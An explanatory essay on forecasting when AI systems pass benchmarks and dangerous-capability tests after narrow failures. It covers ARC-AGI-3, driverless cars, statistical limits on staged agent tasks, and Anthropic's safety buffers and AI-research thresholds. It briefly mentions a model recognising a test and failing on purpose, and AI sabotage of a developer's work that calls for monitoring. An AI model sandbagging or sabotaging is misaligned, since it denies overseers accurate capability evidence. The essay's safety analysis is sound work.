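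Much of the difficulty came from the software connecting models to the games. The standard setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, its oldest moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise old moves. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%, so the change in settings closed more than two-thirds of the gap between the model and the average tester.

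GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize describes a "binary-like pattern" in which leading models play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. In such games, a model can go from a very low score to a very high one just by learning to work out the rules.

Eleven weeks later, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one. At that pace, OpenAI's models would need about ten more months to reach 100% on the standard setup. That estimate is not very reliable, because it rests on two scores and one better way of taking notes could make it obsolete. OpenAI has already passed ARC-AGI-3 if memory between moves counts as part of the model rather than as outside help. Someone who wants to use the model in a product that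 provides such memory can reasonably say that it has passed.

### Driverless cars

In July 1995, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a 2,850-mile drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers on board worked the accelerator and brakes. Many people who saw demonstrations like this expected driverless cars to follow soon.

The dates set for driverless vehicles were mostly too early. According to R&D World, the US Congress set a goal of making one-third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and the armed forces did not come close. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it did not. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened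 the first driverless service to the general public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

The 2% that remained in 1995 was a poor measure of how far the car was from driving itself. The figure left out braking and accelerating, and most of the route was motorway, with no pedestrians or traffic lights. Even on the same roads, a small share of difficult miles can mean a very large gap in reliability. If a car needs a person's help once every 100 miles, and a driverless service could tolerate only one such failure in a million miles, the car has to make 10,000 times fewer errors.

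The desert teams needed a twelvefold improvement after completing 5% of the course. This car has completed 99% of its miles without help, but the distance between its failures must still increase 10,000-fold, which is just over 13 doublings. At the desert teams' pace, that would take about six years. It would probably take much longer, because later doublings depend on fixing rarer faults.

Waymo has since expanded quickly. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that the company was operating in 14 cities, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) described a further expansion in October. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. At that volume,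 a problem that affects one ride in a million would occur more than once a month on average in California alone, so rare cases are much less scarce than they were for a small test fleet.

The length of the wait also depends on which threshold people had in mind. Vehicles could cross an empty desert by 2005 and carry the public around part of one city by 2020. But 31 years after the trip to San Diego, Waymo still limits its service to areas it has chosen, so a car that can drive anywhere a competent person can is still some way off.

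### Why famous cases mislead

These examples are weak evidence that wide gaps close faster than narrow ones, because people are more likely to remember and retell surprising cases than a narrow failure followed by a pass a few months later.

Reporting only surprising results can badly distort the picture. In an invented example, 400 of 500 narrow failures become passes within two years, compared with 100 of 500 wide failures. If journalists write only about the surprises, their readers will see just the 100 narrow failures that did not become passes in that time and the 100 wide ones that did, even though narrow failures were four times as likely to become passes.

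The record of successes has a similar bias. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. To avoid this, they gave five AI systems the same 68 unsolved problems and the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had recently scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solved two of them, and the other four systems solved none.

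### What studies of benchmarks have found

No systematic study appears to have tested how well the distance from a benchmark's threshold predicts when a system will pass it. Such a study would have to fix the thresholds in advance and include benchmarks that no system has passed. It would also have to check whether distance improves a forecast that already uses the recent rate of progress.

The closest work, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), describes three patterns in the best benchmark scores over time: continuous growth, growth followed by a long halt, and a halt followed by a burst. During a halt, a forecaster cannot tell from the score alone whether a burst is coming, so even one who knows how far the score is from a pass and how fast it has been rising can be badly wrong.

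*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated, meaning that the top five models' scores were too close together to separate reliably. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. These figures give little evidence of how soon a pass follows a narrow failure, because the study used a snapshot of scores instead of following each benchmark over time, and its index can count a benchmark as saturated when the best models are all stuck at the same low score.

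Forecasting surveys offer a more direct check, although they collect predictions of the score on a given date, not of when a system will pass. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks. At least one forecast for 2026 did worse. On the prediction site Manifold, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* at one point showed a 57% chance that the best score at the end of 2026 would be between 60% and 80%, and only a 4% chance that it would be 90% or more.

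## Narrow failures on safety tests

Predicting that a model will pass a test later than it actually does can do the most harm when the ability tested is dangerous. Failure is the desired result when AI developers test whether their models could help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, or could set up their own servers and acquire money.

A developer whose model narrowly fails a weapons test would like the capability gap to be large, whereas after a narrow failure in a mathematics contest it would like the gap to be small. An easily fixed fault is also less comforting on a weapons test, because anyone who steals the model could correct the fault too.

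### Unequal costs of error

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to delay a model's release and add safeguards. The model is either near to having a dangerous ability or distant from it. In this invented example, the safeguards work perfectly and the costs are:

| | The model is near | The model is distant |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | $20 million | $20 million |
| Release without them | $1 billion | Nothing |

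Adding the safeguards wastes $20 million if the model is distant, but leaving them out when the model is near costs $980 million more than adding them would have. The safeguards are therefore worth adding if the chance that the model is near is above 2%.

Suppose the developer puts the chance of a near model at 1% before testing. The expected harm is $10 million, so the delay isn't worth it. The model then fails the test but gets most of the way through, which favours a near model by 4 to 1. The chance rises to about 4% and the expected harm to $39 million, so the safeguards become worthwhile. The model is still about 96% likely to be distant, so the near-miss justifies precautions without showing that the gap is small.

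The answer depends heavily on the costs. If the harm were $200 million, the developer would need a 10% chance that the model was near in order to justify holding it back, and so should release it. Few people would claim to know the cost of a catastrophe to within a factor of five, so two people can agree about a test result and reasonably disagree about whether to release the model.

### What a record with no successes can show

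A developer that wants to show its model is far from succeeding at a task might start with a run of failures. Ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence, because a model with a 31% success rate would still fail all ten about 2.5% of the time. The upper limit on the true success rate, at 97.5% confidence, is therefore 31%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 370 failures in a row.

Testing a task in stages can give a much lower limit. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a record from a 2024 test by Phuong's group at Google DeepMind. The task had four stages, and the testers started the agent ten times at each one. Two early Gemini models failed all forty unguided runs.

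If the success rate is the same at every stage, forty failures are compatible with a rate of up to 8.8%, because an agent with that rate would fail all forty attempts about 2.5% of the time (0.912⁴⁰). It would pass all four stages in a row about once in 16,600 tries (0.088⁴). If the rates differed between stages but were still compatible with the record, this would be even rarer.

A deployed agent may try many times, though, and its chance of eventually finishing depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at a single stage as one attempt and calculate how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends it back to the start, the number is 185, according to a computer-assisted proof (a simpler formula guarantees 169). If the agent keeps every stage it has passed, the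 number is only 10.

With restarts, the agent needs four successes in a row, whereas an agent that keeps its progress needs four in total. For *k* stages, a small success rate *p* at each and *B* attempts, the chance of finishing is roughly

with restarts: *B* × *p*ᵏ

with progress kept: (*B* × *p*)ᵏ / *k*!

On a four-stage task, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk that an agent finishes if it restarts after every failure, but multiplies that risk by about 16 if it keeps its progress. An agent that passes each stage 8.8% of the time has just under a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts if it restarts, and a 98% chance of finishing within 100 if it keeps its progress.

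The amount of testing needed differs just as much. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, a tester needs about 1,200 failed runs if the agent restarts and about 16 million if it keeps its progress. Much computer work is closer to the second case, because files and passwords that an agent obtains one day are usually still available the next.

A near-miss is much less reassuring. Suppose an agent passes the first three stages every time and fails the fourth in all ten runs. Only those ten failures now put a useful upper limit on the agent's chance of completing the task in a single run, which could be as high as 31% instead of 1 in 16,600.

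### Success rates in use

All these limits assume that the agent's success rates are never higher in use than in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the series of attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the test does not check it. It fails if the agent learns from its attempts, or if testers prepare starting points that are harder than those the agent would reach by itself. Their model also excludes skipped stages and alternative routes, although agents in milestone tests often succeeded by routes that nobody had planned.

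A shared cause can also make the assumption false. Suppose a task has two stages, and a stolen password gets an agent through both on 5% of computer networks and through neither on the rest. Testing each stage separately on fresh networks would show a 5% success rate for each, and multiplying those rates gives a 0.25% chance of passing both. The real chance is 5%, because an agent that passes the first stage always passes the second.

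A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. More failed runs would not show that such a model lacks the capability, since it could keep failing on purpose.

### Buffers and early-warning levels

Tests can miss an ability, so a developer can decide to act at a capability level below the dangerous one. The gap between the two levels is a safety buffer. A developer can also set a lower early-warning level that triggers more testing or preparation instead of the full safeguards.

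In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer. Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. It instead required a positive case that its models were sufficiently far from the thresholds, with informal estimates of how much further training and research would improve their results.

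In the same revision, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would prompt further tests and faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically need them. The company had concluded that the level of ability it had first chosen did not justify those safeguards.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with its existing safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds beyond which stronger safeguards were required. A model's failure on a capability test was therefore not enough by itself to justify keeping the existing safeguards. After a near-miss, the company would have had to argue that the model was still far away or else strengthen its safeguards.

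Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, relies more on argument than on fixed levels. One of its thresholds applies once it is merely plausible that AI systems could sabotage a company's work in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. At first, a developer can argue mainly that its systems lack this ability. As that becomes harder to argue, Anthropic expects the developer to need some combination of monitoring, restrictions on the systems and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive. Precautions can therefore begin before anyone has shown that a system is capable of such sabotage. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

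The policy's most demanding threshold covers automating research, and Anthropic's tests for it focus on AI research. The company notes there that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter precautions.

### A threshold met by expectation

Models would meet the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They would also meet it if the company were to "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and further acceleration seems likely.

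The doubling test produced a near-miss. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

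In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If we treat that interval as a range of belief, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is at least 2. The shortfall of 0.1 also depends on the scale of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and stretching that scale slightly could move the estimate above the threshold of 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

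On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said the decision was not based on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, it had published a document on its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model, which it did not think had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

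A company has good reason to act on an expected doubling, because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, and waiting to observe the doubling means reacting late. Anthropic disclosed on 2 November that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

Outsiders cannot check a private forecast. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also redacted forecasts from METR's report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up could help others go faster.

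On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon. The company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its precautions are good enough.

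### The objection that buffers are arbitrary

If nobody has measured how far a model is from a threshold, a sixfold buffer seems no better justified than a threefold or twentyfold one. A buffer that is too small gives false comfort, and one that is too large leads to burdensome safeguards on harmless models. Anthropic conceded much of this objection when it explained why it dropped its figure. Ability also has no agreed unit, which makes the problem worse, since a buffer of fixed size may cover a large improvement at one point on the scale and a small one at another.

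A safety buffer has to cover how much a model's score could rise before the next test, plus what the last test could have missed. Developers can estimate both in test points, and the buffer doesn't have to match the true capability gap. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of a dangerous ability with a threshold of 60. Scores have been rising by 3 points a month and the next test is four months away, so the score could rise by 12 points. Measurement error could hide another 5, and better prompts or software could add 6. The total is 23, more than the margin of 20, so the developer should act now. If the next test were two months away, the total would be 17 and the developer could wait.

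Any of these figures could be wrong, especially the growth rate, but critics can challenge them one at a time. The threshold is the weakest part of the calculation, since somebody has to show that a score of 60 corresponds to real danger.

Developers could also set limits on a quantity they can measure more precisely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage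 of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A model could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still gain a dangerous ability then.

Even an arbitrary buffer is useful because a developer must choose it before seeing the result. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is arbitrary, because 31 is barely more dangerous, but drivers cannot renegotiate it once they are late. Anthropic's current approach gives up some of that protection. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that a policy built on flexibility and "strong argument", which the company can change at any time, depends on trust. After a near-miss, that requires a lot of trust, because the company judging the size of the gap would be hurt by a delay, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a mistake.
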